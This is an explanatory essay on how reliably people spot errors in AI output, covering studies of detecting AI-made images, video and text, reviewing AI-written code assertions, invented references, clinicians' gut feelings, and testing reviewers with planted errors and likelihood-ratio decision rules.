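*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large online experiment in which people tried to tell real photographs of faces from portraits generated by GPT-4o and Imagen 3. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalysed the data, people recognised 84.7% of the AI portraits and mistook 14.3% of the photographs for AI. They were therefore about six times as likely to call an image artificial when it was AI-generated as when it was a real photograph. Among 1,667 people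 who rated their confidence, those who were more confident tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.38.

About two-thirds of people said they judged the portraits by their painting-like look. That style was common in July 2025, when the researchers made the portraits, but images from a generator without it would lack this cue. Accuracy already differed between the two generators, at 80% for GPT-4o and 89% for Imagen 3.

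People have done less well in other picture experiments. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) cites research in which people classified only 61% of images correctly. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people detected far fewer AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors when these came from more advanced generators. Training may help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that it made intelligence analysts better at telling AI images from photographs.

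Video now seems harder to judge than portraits. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips artificial. They were thus only 1.2 times as likely to call a Veo 3 clip artificial as a real one, so their suspicion was nearly worthless as evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1.2). They misjudged real footage of natural scenery about half the time.

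In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested a more worrying case, in which one person speaks to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The fakes came from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. People recognised 52.6% of them and mistook 24% of the real videos for fakes. In two other collections, which rely more on swapping or animating faces, people had caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes and misjudged real videos about as often. They were thus about 3 times as likely to flag a fake as a real video in those collections, but 2.2 times as likely with the newer fakes.

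### How frequent users recognise AI-written articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a large difference between novices and frequent users in how well they detected AI-written articles. Nine people each read 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o under the same titles. Four of them rarely or never used AI for writing, while the other five often used it for tasks such as editing or drafting text.

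The frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI. The novices caught 56.7% and mistook about 52%, so they did little better than guessing. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

| Material | AI systems | AI-made items people caught | Real or human-made items they accused | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
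|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | GPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% | 14% | 6 |
| Videos of people speaking | Seven generators from 2025–26 | 53% | 24% | 2.2 |
| Videos made from a description | Veo 3 | 43% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Articles, read by novices | GPT-4o | 57% | 52% | 1.1 |
| Articles, read by frequent users | GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | More than 20 |

Novices and frequent users of AI looked at some of the same features of text but drew different conclusions. Novices took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while frequent users knew which words AI systems overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Novices also expected people to write more grammatically than AI does, but frequent users knew that people make more mistakes.

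Russell and colleagues didn't train the participants or tell them which answers were wrong. The frequent users had probably learned to identify AI text through their own work. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that the draft is AI-generated, so each one is a labelled example that she can compare with her own writing and other people's.

These results don't show that every frequent user is this good, because Russell and colleagues first found one nearly perfect reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The readers also highlighted passages and wrote a paragraph to explain each verdict, which takes much longer than a gut reaction.

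The skill could also vanish when the AI changed. One of the five caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles even after the researchers had them paraphrased, but only 17% of the articles from a newer model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers also told o1-pro to make its writing seem more human. This reader had relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author. The other four still caught at least 87% of those articles, so a majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles in the study.

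All these models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones. Even if they do, both people and AIs can write accurate or false articles, so recognising the author doesn't replace checking the content.

### Wrong assertions about program code

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, could detect errors in assertions written by AI. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Developers can ask an AI to write assertions so that they have less code to review, but this helps only if they can tell whether the assertions are right.

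Each programmer judged assertions by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 about a series of short functions, each shown with a description. They rejected 49.0% of the wrong assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones, which gives a rejection a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and an acceptance one of 0.69. If one assertion in four is wrong, a rejection raises the chance of error from 25% to only 39%, and an acceptance lowers it to 19%. Programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

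One function returns the items that two lists have in common, with each item listed once. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. An incorrect assertion expects [1, 1], so it raises an error when the function works properly. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it.

The percentages for five of the functions suggest what may have gone wrong:

| Function | Flagged the wrong assertion | Flagged the correct assertion |
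|---|---|---|
| Find the items two lists share | 10% | 8% |
| Check whether any two numbers are close together | 18% | 23% |
| Match parentheses | 82% | 82% |
| Choose a number from a range | 60% | 39% |
| Check three numbers, including that they are integers | 75% | 18% |

For the first three functions, programmers flagged the correct assertion about as often as the wrong one, so they may have been responding to how an assertion looked rather than whether it was right. These are extreme cases, because Kaufman and colleagues picked the three functions with the largest differences between the two accuracies and the two with the smallest. Each percentage comes from only a dozen or so answers. But the cases illustrate how someone can score respectably on correct assertions without being able to tell them from wrong ones.

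The last function was easier because programmers could compare the description with the assertion piece by piece and see that the wrong assertion left out the requirement that all three numbers be integers.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud about these five functions. Of 50 answers, 12 involved intuition, meaning that the person felt the assertion was right or wrong without working it out. Seven of the 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused these errors, because people may have resorted to it when an assertion was too hard to analyse, and only three answers relied on intuition alone.

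Programmers in the main experiment typically spent well over a minute on each assertion, so it didn't test snap judgements either. Those who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who missed it took 97. Quicker reviewers might do even worse.

AI-written comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy, and comments that left out one of the assertion's requirements seem to have reduced it. Programmers who read these incomplete comments were more confident, but they were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment. This difference in accuracy could be chance.

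Programmers with more experience were no more accurate in this experiment. Most programmers get quick feedback when they run code, but a wrong assertion may pass every case they try. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run tests and still missed many wrong programs. Neither group reliably caught wrong output, though current models may make different mistakes from the older models used in both experiments.

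An approval rate alone can't show how well people review code. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that software engineering students rated 82% of 962 AI outputs as perfect, but that figure doesn't show whether they were right about nearly all of those outputs or missed many faults.

### Invented references and findings that may not hold up

An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, with a plausible author, title and journal. A specialist might feel uneasy because she has never heard of the paper, but she will feel the same about many real, obscure papers. Looking up the reference is quicker and far more reliable than judging it by how plausible or familiar it seems.

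Qualified readers have often failed to notice references that an AI invented. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Lawyers have also signed court filings that cite nonexistent decisions.

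These cases show that review can fail, but not how often. To work that out, researchers would also need to know how many papers or filings with invented references somebody caught. The conference reviewers may not have looked at the references at all, in which case they never applied their intuition to them. Naito also cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026, so human reviewers may not have read every paper.

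Lack of time probably makes such failures more likely. Naito describes research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours for each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The research covered patent applications in general, but the same pressure would affect someone with a growing pile of AI-written reports.

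Checking facts takes more than looking up references, and extra time doesn't always help. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers had time to research each question but were no more accurate than the AI they were checking.

Predicting whether a published finding will hold up is hard to learn, because researchers find out only if another team repeats the experiment, which can take years. A researcher may read thousands of papers and learn what happened to very few of the results. She may also hear more about findings that failed than about those that held up, which would teach her to be too suspicious. So if she reviews AI-generated hypotheses or research summaries, her feeling that a result is too good to be true may be largely untrained.

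To compare laypeople, experts and AI models fairly, researchers would have to ask all three about the same findings before anyone had repeated the experiments. Otherwise a model's training data might include the outcome, and an expert might have heard it from a colleague. Researchers would also need to count the sound findings that each group doubted.

### Doctors' feelings about sick children

Some of the best measurements of gut feeling come from medicine, but they concern patients rather than AI output. If the doctors in Van den Bruel and colleagues' study had acted on every uneasy feeling about a child who seemed only mildly ill, they could have caught two of the six serious infections in this group, but they would also have raised 44 false alarms. With so few serious cases, the likelihood ratio for this group is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82).

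The strongest common source of the doctors' unease was a parent's concern that this illness was different from any the child had had before. Drowsiness, unusual breathing, weight loss and convulsions also made doctors uneasy, but a high temperature made no difference.

Doctors didn't always act on the feeling. At the first visit, they didn't refer nine of the 21 children who later went to hospital with a serious infection, even though they had felt uneasy about four of the nine.

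More experienced doctors had such feelings less often, and their feelings were no more accurate than those of junior doctors. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors learn with experience to include the cues in their conscious assessment. At the hospital in Riga, however, Urbane and colleagues found that alarm was less informative when it came from trainees than from senior doctors. Neither study was large enough to settle whether experience makes these feelings more accurate.

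The English study of children with coughs, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, involved 518 clinicians. It linked their unease to signs such as pallor, fast breathing and crackling sounds in the chest, all of which a doctor can write down. This may help explain why their unease did not help predict return visits after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

If a doctor has examined a sick child and the AI system advising her has only the written record, her unease about its advice may reflect something missing from the record, and she has good reason to look again. If she has only the AI's summary, she can't see how drowsy the child is or hear how worried the parent sounds, so her reaction may depend on how well the summary reads.

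The likelihood ratios from Flanders and Riga don't show how well a doctor would do in either situation. Researchers would need to give doctors both correct and incorrect AI advice, record their first reactions, and count how often they flagged each kind. They should test doctors with and without access to the patient, because the results could be quite different.

### How well the conditions for skilled intuition predict the results

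The table compares Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, reliable cues and a chance to learn them, with what researchers have measured.

| What people judge | Are there reliable cues? | Can people learn them? | What the conditions predict | Hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to easy visual questions | Yes, in the picture | Yes, in everyday life | Good | – |
| Motion in generated video* | Yes, if the glitch is visible | Yes, in everyday life | Good | Hits exceed false alarms by 25–62 points |
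| Whether a portrait is by AI* | Yes, but they change | Seldom, because viewers rarely learn the truth | Poor | 85% / 14% |
| Whether a video of a speaker is by AI* | Few | Seldom | Poor | 53% / 24% |
| Whether an article is by AI (frequent users)* | Yes, but they change | Yes, from their own use | Good | 93% / 3% |
| Whether an article is by AI (novices)* | Yes, but they change | No | Poor | 57% / 52% |
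| AI-written assertions about code* | Yes, in the logic | Partly, by running code | Fair | 49% / 26% |
| Invented references | Few without looking them up | Yes, if people look them up | Poor | – |
| Whether a finding will hold up | Some | Slowly and for few findings | Poor | – |
| Seriously ill children (Flanders) | Yes | Partly, from later outcomes | Fair to good | 62% / 3% |
| AI medical advice | Depends on access to the patient | Depends on follow-up | Unclear | – |

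(A dash marks a judgement for which the studies above give no hit and false-alarm rates. An asterisk marks results that newer AI systems may have overtaken.)

The conditions best explain the results for AI-written articles. Both groups read the same texts, but only the frequent users had had much chance to learn the cues, and only they did well. The conditions also help explain why one frequent user failed with o1-pro's articles, because that reader had learned a cue that stopped being reliable.

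Kahneman and Klein's conditions for acquiring a skill explain the portrait results less well. People rarely find out which faces online are artificial, yet they caught most of the AI portraits. The painting-like look may have been so obvious that people didn't need to learn to spot it.

Programmers did worse than the conditions might suggest, and experience didn't help. This could be because their expertise was fractionated: they were skilled at writing and running code but had little skill at judging assertions. Only one of the ten programmers in the think-aloud study had a lot of experience writing assertions, so the others may have had too little practice for a fair test.

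The predictions in the table are also easier to make after seeing the results. Someone could have predicted that programmers would fail because they lack feedback on assertions, or that they would succeed because they have spent years running code. Researchers could test the predictions more rigorously by rating the cues and feedback for each task before measuring how well people do.

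## Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

Even when a task offers cues people can learn, a team still has to test how reliable a particular reviewer's first impressions are by showing her outputs that testers already know to be right or wrong. A good AI system produces few wrong outputs, so testers usually have to add planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted to measure whether she notices them.

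*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that many organisations treat having a human reviewer as evidence of control. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge for themselves. Planted errors test only part of this, namely how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

### Running the test

A team can run the test in six steps:

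1. Collect outputs of the kind she normally reviews, and establish by slow, reliable means which ones are correct.
2. Plant one error in each of some correct outputs, and leave the others alone.
3. Shuffle the outputs and show her each one briefly. Ask whether it looks wrong, looks right or gives her no feeling either way.
4. Ask her for the probability, as a percentage, that this first impression is right.
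5. Let her analyse the output as she usually would, and record her final verdict separately.
6. Calculate her hit rate, her false-alarm rate and the likelihood ratios of her alarm and her silence, each with its uncertainty.

The reviewer has to give her first impression before she analyzes the text, because once she has found an error, she can't easily recall whether it bothered her beforehand. A time limit, perhaps 30 seconds a page, helps keep her from analyzing. Comparing her first impression with her final verdict then shows how much the analysis added.

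Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) is a good example, although its reviewers were AI models. The outputs were short briefs on three companies' quarterly results, and the planted errors included a figure from an earlier period, a year-to-date figure in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, and a figure with two digits swapped. All of these look like ordinary financial figures, and the testers could check each one against the companies' filings.

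Errors can also be omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors each saw 18 drafts, four of which contained errors.

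A carelessly planted error can be easier to spot than a real one. If a tester changes one figure in a table but not the total, the reviewer may notice that the column doesn't add up. An AI system that misread the same figure might well have calculated the total from it, making the mistake harder to see. Testers should therefore carry each error through the rest of the output. They can also ask a colleague to guess which outputs they altered.

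### Twenty planted errors or two hundred

The invented reviewer from the beginning flagged 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, which gave her alarm a likelihood ratio of 6 and her silence one of 0.44. A real test can only estimate such figures. With *n*<sub>w</sub> wrong outputs and *n*<sub>c</sub> correct ones, let

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1-H}{H\,n_w}+\frac{1-F}{F\,n_c}}$$

Dividing and multiplying the measured ratio *H*/*F* by *e*^(1.96*s*) gives the two ends of an approximate 95% confidence interval. For silence, the same formula works with 1 − *H* in place of *H* and 1 − *F* in place of *F*. If her measured rates were exactly 60% and 10%, the intervals would be:

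| | 20 wrong, 20 correct | 20 wrong, 200 correct | 200 wrong, 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 39–78% | 39–78% | 53–67% |
| False-alarm rate | 3–30% | 7–15% | 7–15% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 1.5–23 | 3.5–10 | 3.9–9.2 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.25–0.78 | 0.26–0.76 | 0.37–0.53 |

After the smallest test, the team would hardly know whether to take her alarms seriously. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the chance that an output she flags is wrong could be anywhere from 7% to 55%. With 200 outputs of each kind, that range narrows to between 17% and 33%.

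In the smallest test, most of the uncertainty about her alarm comes from having only two false alarms. Adding 180 correct outputs therefore narrows the interval for her alarm almost as much as adding 180 correct outputs and 180 errors, and correct outputs are usually easier to get than realistic errors. But it narrows the interval for her silence very little, because that depends on how many errors she misses.

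A reviewer who raises no false alarms seems to have an infinite likelihood ratio. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common correction that treats zero false alarms in *N* correct outputs as a rate of 1/(2*N*). With a hit rate of 60%, the reviewer's ratio is then 24 if she saw 20 correct outputs and 240 if she saw 200, so it depends heavily on the size of the test. With the same hit rate, a reviewer whose true false-alarm rate is 14% has a ratio of only 4.3, but she would still raise no false alarms on 20 correct outputs about one time in 20.

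### Experts who checked an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy, examples and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first watched 12 videos and scored them on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each score.

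The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the changes. They later dropped 8 of the 34 altered scores, because the experts' own scores showed no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an alarm, the experts caught 44% of the remaining planted errors. They also raised an alarm about 10% of the 80 unaltered scores that were within a point of the reference score. This gives

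$$\text{LR}_{\text{alarm}}=\frac{0.44}{0.10}=4.4 \qquad\qquad \text{LR}_{\text{no alarm}}=\frac{0.56}{0.90}\approx 0.62$$

If 5% of outputs are wrong, the odds of error before review are 1 to 19. If the reviewer flags an output, its odds of error rise by Bayes' rule to 4.4 to 19, a probability of about 19%. If the reviewer doesn't flag it, they fall to 0.62 to 19, or about 3%. A 5% error rate is plausible here, since 6 of the 86 unaltered scores (7%) were more than a point away from the reference.

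The result depends on which errors the researchers plant. Experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. With a false alarm rate of 10% throughout, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would range from 2.9 to 5.5. A team that plants bigger errors than its system makes will therefore overrate its reviewers. Experts also noticed overly generous scores more often (51%) than overly harsh ones (40%).

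The 44% is also an average over 12 people. A single expert with about the same rates would have flagged 11 of the 26 planted errors and 8 of the 80 correct scores. The 95% interval for her likelihood ratio would run from about 1.9 to 9.4, so the chance that a score she flags is wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 33%.

The experts had watched and scored each video before they saw the AI's score, so Dong and colleagues measured considered judgements rather than first impressions. One researcher, who had read the AI's comments, set the reference scores. But the experts told planted errors from correct scores about as well when the team based the reference on the experts' unaided scores instead.

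### Programmers who missed silent defects

A silent defect is a fault that passes the visible checks and gives no outward sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people deal with such defects in code written by a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on request. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used the agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality.

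The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

How many programmers caught a defect depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 fixed a billing function that ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes that fault, because the total should be zero. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that correctly merged overlapping classes in the same room but also wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Average confidence was above 4 for both functions. These programmers would have seemed either quite good or hopeless as reviewers, depending on which of the two defects was planted alone.

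In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed a defect, they went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong result on the screen, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. In four more, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

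People also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative than their confidence ratings. Thoroughness averaged 4.14 for the defects people fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparisons between people were much less useful, because those who generally rated themselves highly didn't reliably spend longer or run more tests than others. So a reviewer learns more by comparing her thoroughness with her own usual level than by judging how thorough she is in general.

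People gave these ratings after they had finished, so feeling thorough may partly be a result of having found the defect. The study doesn't show whether reviewers who have found nothing should be reassured by feeling thorough. People also spent longer when they recognised the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

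A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. They fixed 12 of 24 (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The 9% is more surprising than the 50% because it is further from 39%. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

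Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study reports no false-alarm rate, so it can't provide a likelihood ratio.

### Why people miss rare errors

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One of them said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Psychologists have studied something similar in visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

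In the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where cancers were common. A test differs from clinical work in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

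When targets are rare, people seem to give up sooner and to demand more evidence before they say that a target is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer of the objects in each image. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "no target", but no reliable change in *d′*, which measures the ability to tell images with a target from images without one. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may exaggerate the effect. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably.

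The shift makes sense for a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible. If half of all outputs are wrong, she should flag an output whenever the evidence favours an error at all. If 1% are wrong, she should flag it only when the evidence is at least 99 times as probable for a wrong output as for a correct one. That policy misses many errors, so it is a poor choice when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

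An AI system that is wrong 5% of the time may be wrong in dozens of ways, each of them very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on players of an airport-screening game who searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

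Nearly all this evidence comes from people searching pictures. A reviewer reading a proof may behave differently, but it would be unwise to assume so. If she too becomes more reluctant to flag anything when errors are rare, a test in which half the outputs are wrong will overstate the share of errors she catches at work. It will also overstate how much evidence her silence gives that an output is correct, and it may understate how much evidence a flag gives that an output is wrong.

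Testing a reviewer at a realistic error rate takes far more outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a test with 20 planted errors needs 2,000 outputs, and one with 200 needs 20,000. That is too many to review as a separate exercise, so the practical solution is to plant the errors in her ordinary work.

### Planting errors in everyday work

Airports already test screeners this way, using threat image projection. The system adds images of bombs and bomb parts at random to X-rays of real carry-on bags, drawing on a collection of tens of thousands, according to the US Transportation Security Administration's page *Covert Testing*. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such a system and use it to identify screeners who miss too much. When a screener spots one of the images, the system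 immediately reveals that it was fake.

A team could plant errors among AI outputs in the same way, provided it removes each one before anybody uses the output. It would also have the same difficulty making the errors realistic. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of the projected images, the screeners noticed artefacts in 24% of them. A screener who learns to recognise the artefacts will score well without getting any better at finding bombs.

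Planting errors also changes how the reviewer performs. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the real trials. People found more of the Ts in the real trials when the researchers scattered 50 extra trials with a T among 250 real ones and showed the answer after each extra trial. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

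In another of their experiments, people searched for either a T or an O. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other. In a further experiment, 80% of the extra trials contained the same letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling that letter and didn't search more of the display, which suggests why they had improved at finding only one letter.

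So a reviewer who meets planted errors every day may catch more real errors of the same kind, and her measured hit rate will apply only while the planting continues. It is less clear whether planting errors is worth doing as a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with known cases inserted was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

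Using two reviewers may also help less than a team expects. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same small share of positive cases all lean towards answering "negative", so they tend to make the same mistakes, and combining their answers doesn't cancel them out.

### Errors nobody thought to plant

A tester can plant only the errors she can think of. If she has the same training as the reviewer, both may overlook the same kinds of mistake, and the test will not show that the reviewer misses them.

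One video in the study by Dong and colleagues taught that cells copy their DNA during Prophase I, a stage of cell division, when they actually do so before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored the video on their own, though one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI noticed the mistake. The researchers had excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge to spot, so the 44% catch rate doesn't cover errors like this one.

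A team can look for unforeseen errors by thoroughly checking a random sample of real outputs that its reviewer passed. Suppose she flags 100 outputs and passes 1,000. Full checks find errors in 20 of the flagged outputs and in 3 of a random 100 that she passed. That suggests about 30 wrong outputs among the 1,000, so she caught about 20 of 50, a hit rate of 40%. If she had caught 60% of the planted errors, the team might suspect that they were too easy.

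The team would need more checks to be sure. Three errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate between 1% and 8.5%, which puts her hit rate between 19% and 67%. But finding even one of the three could be useful if it is a kind of error nobody had thought of, because the team can plant errors of that kind in the next test.

Reviewers might also prepare for unforeseen errors by learning what correct outputs look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes novices who learned to recognise 14 categories of safe items and could then search simulated baggage effectively, though they had never practised on threats. This training is harder to apply to AI outputs, where a wrong figure may look just like a correct one, but it could help with outputs that follow a regular form.

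### Does feedback improve detection or confidence?

Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes as one of the things that help overseers interpret warning signs correctly. Dissanayake and colleagues gave their programmers such feedback once, after the first round, by showing them which of their three solutions had failed. The programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second.

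Participants checked better in the second round, recognising 54% of the defects compared with 31% in the first. They checked about as often, going beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second. One participant said the feedback had suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". However, everyone received the feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. Knowing about the traps may also have helped only because the second round contained them too.

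When errors are rare, feedback after every output can do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "no target" was larger in experiments that told people after each trial whether they were right. This is likely because such feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who hears 99 times in a row that she was right to pass an output will probably check the hundredth less carefully. Summaries after a whole block of trials showed no such effect, but all the estimates came from a single publication.

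This may explain why feedback on frequent planted errors is more promising. In their final experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether people needed the feedback. They concluded that the extra trials helped by making targets seem more common, not only by providing feedback.

The programmers' confidence hardly changed after feedback, averaging 4.17 on silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second. It was still almost as high for the defects they missed as for those they fixed. They had only three results to learn from, whereas a meteorologist can check hundreds of forecasts. The scale may not have helped either, because a rating of "4 out of 5" can't be checked against how often the reviewer is right. A reviewer who says "90%" and is right 70% of the time can see that she should lower her figure.

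The Brier score measures how costly such overconfidence is. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability she gave that her verdict was right and *o* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. If she always says 90% and is right 70% of the time, her score is

$$0.7\times(0.9-1)^2+0.3\times(0.9-0)^2=0.25$$

She would get the same score by always saying 50%. If she always said 70%, her score would improve to 0.21, though her verdicts would be no more accurate. But a constant 70% wouldn't separate her right verdicts from her wrong ones, and the programmers' ratings barely separated theirs.

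## Deciding what to do when a result feels right or wrong

Once a reviewer knows her rough hit and false-alarm rates from a test with planted errors, she can decide in advance how to act on her first impressions. She can accept the output unchecked, order a further check, or replace the AI's answer with her own. A feeling far too weak to justify replacing the answer may still be a good reason to spend ten minutes checking it.

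### How strong a feeling has to be

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, given the reviewer's reaction to it. Accepting a wrong output costs *L*, and a check costs *c*. If the check always finds the error in time, paying *c* removes an expected loss of *pL*, so the check is worthwhile when

$$pL > c$$

If an error would cost £1,000 and a check costs £100, a reviewer should check any output that has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

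Overriding is riskier, because she throws away a correct answer whenever her feeling is mistaken. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, both kinds of mistake cost the same, and no check is available. She should then override the AI only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the odds of error before her reaction are (1 − *a*) to *a*. Her reaction multiplies them by its likelihood ratio (LR), and the result has to exceed 1:

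$$\text{LR}\times\frac{1-a}{a} > 1 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{LR} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The table shows both rules applied to the invented reviewer from the beginning. The reviewer's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 6, and their silence has a ratio of 0.44.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error after an alarm | 40% | 5.7% |
| Chance of error after no alarm | 4.7% | 0.4% |
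| Check everything if a check costs less than | 4.7% of the loss | 0.4% of the loss |
| Check only flagged outputs if it costs | 4.7–40% of the loss | 0.4–5.7% of the loss |
| Check nothing if it costs more than | 40% of the loss | 5.7% of the loss |
| Likelihood ratio needed to override | 9 | 99 |

Her alarm never justifies overriding the AI here. But if a check costs £100 and an error costs £1,000, she should check the outputs she flags from the less accurate AI and accept the rest. With the more accurate AI, even a flagged output isn't worth £100 to check, though it would be if an error cost £2,000. Her feeling affects the decision only when the price of a check is in the middle range. If checks are cheaper than that, she should check everything.

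Overriding the AI takes even more evidence when a check is available. An override has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so it is better than checking only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*/*L*. With the figures above, she would have to be 90% sure that the AI was wrong. For the less accurate system, that requires a likelihood ratio of 81.

Many questions also have more than two possible answers. A doctor can be right that the AI's diagnosis is wrong and then replace it with another wrong one, so she should override it only if her own answer is more likely to be correct than the AI's. The threshold also changes when one mistake does more harm than the other. If wrongly overriding does a third as much harm as wrongly accepting, the 9 in the table becomes 3.

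*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in computer-learned policies for deciding when to involve a person. When the AI's advice was right about 60% of the time, the policies used a lot of human input if it was free and became more selective as its price rose.

### What happens when people override an AI

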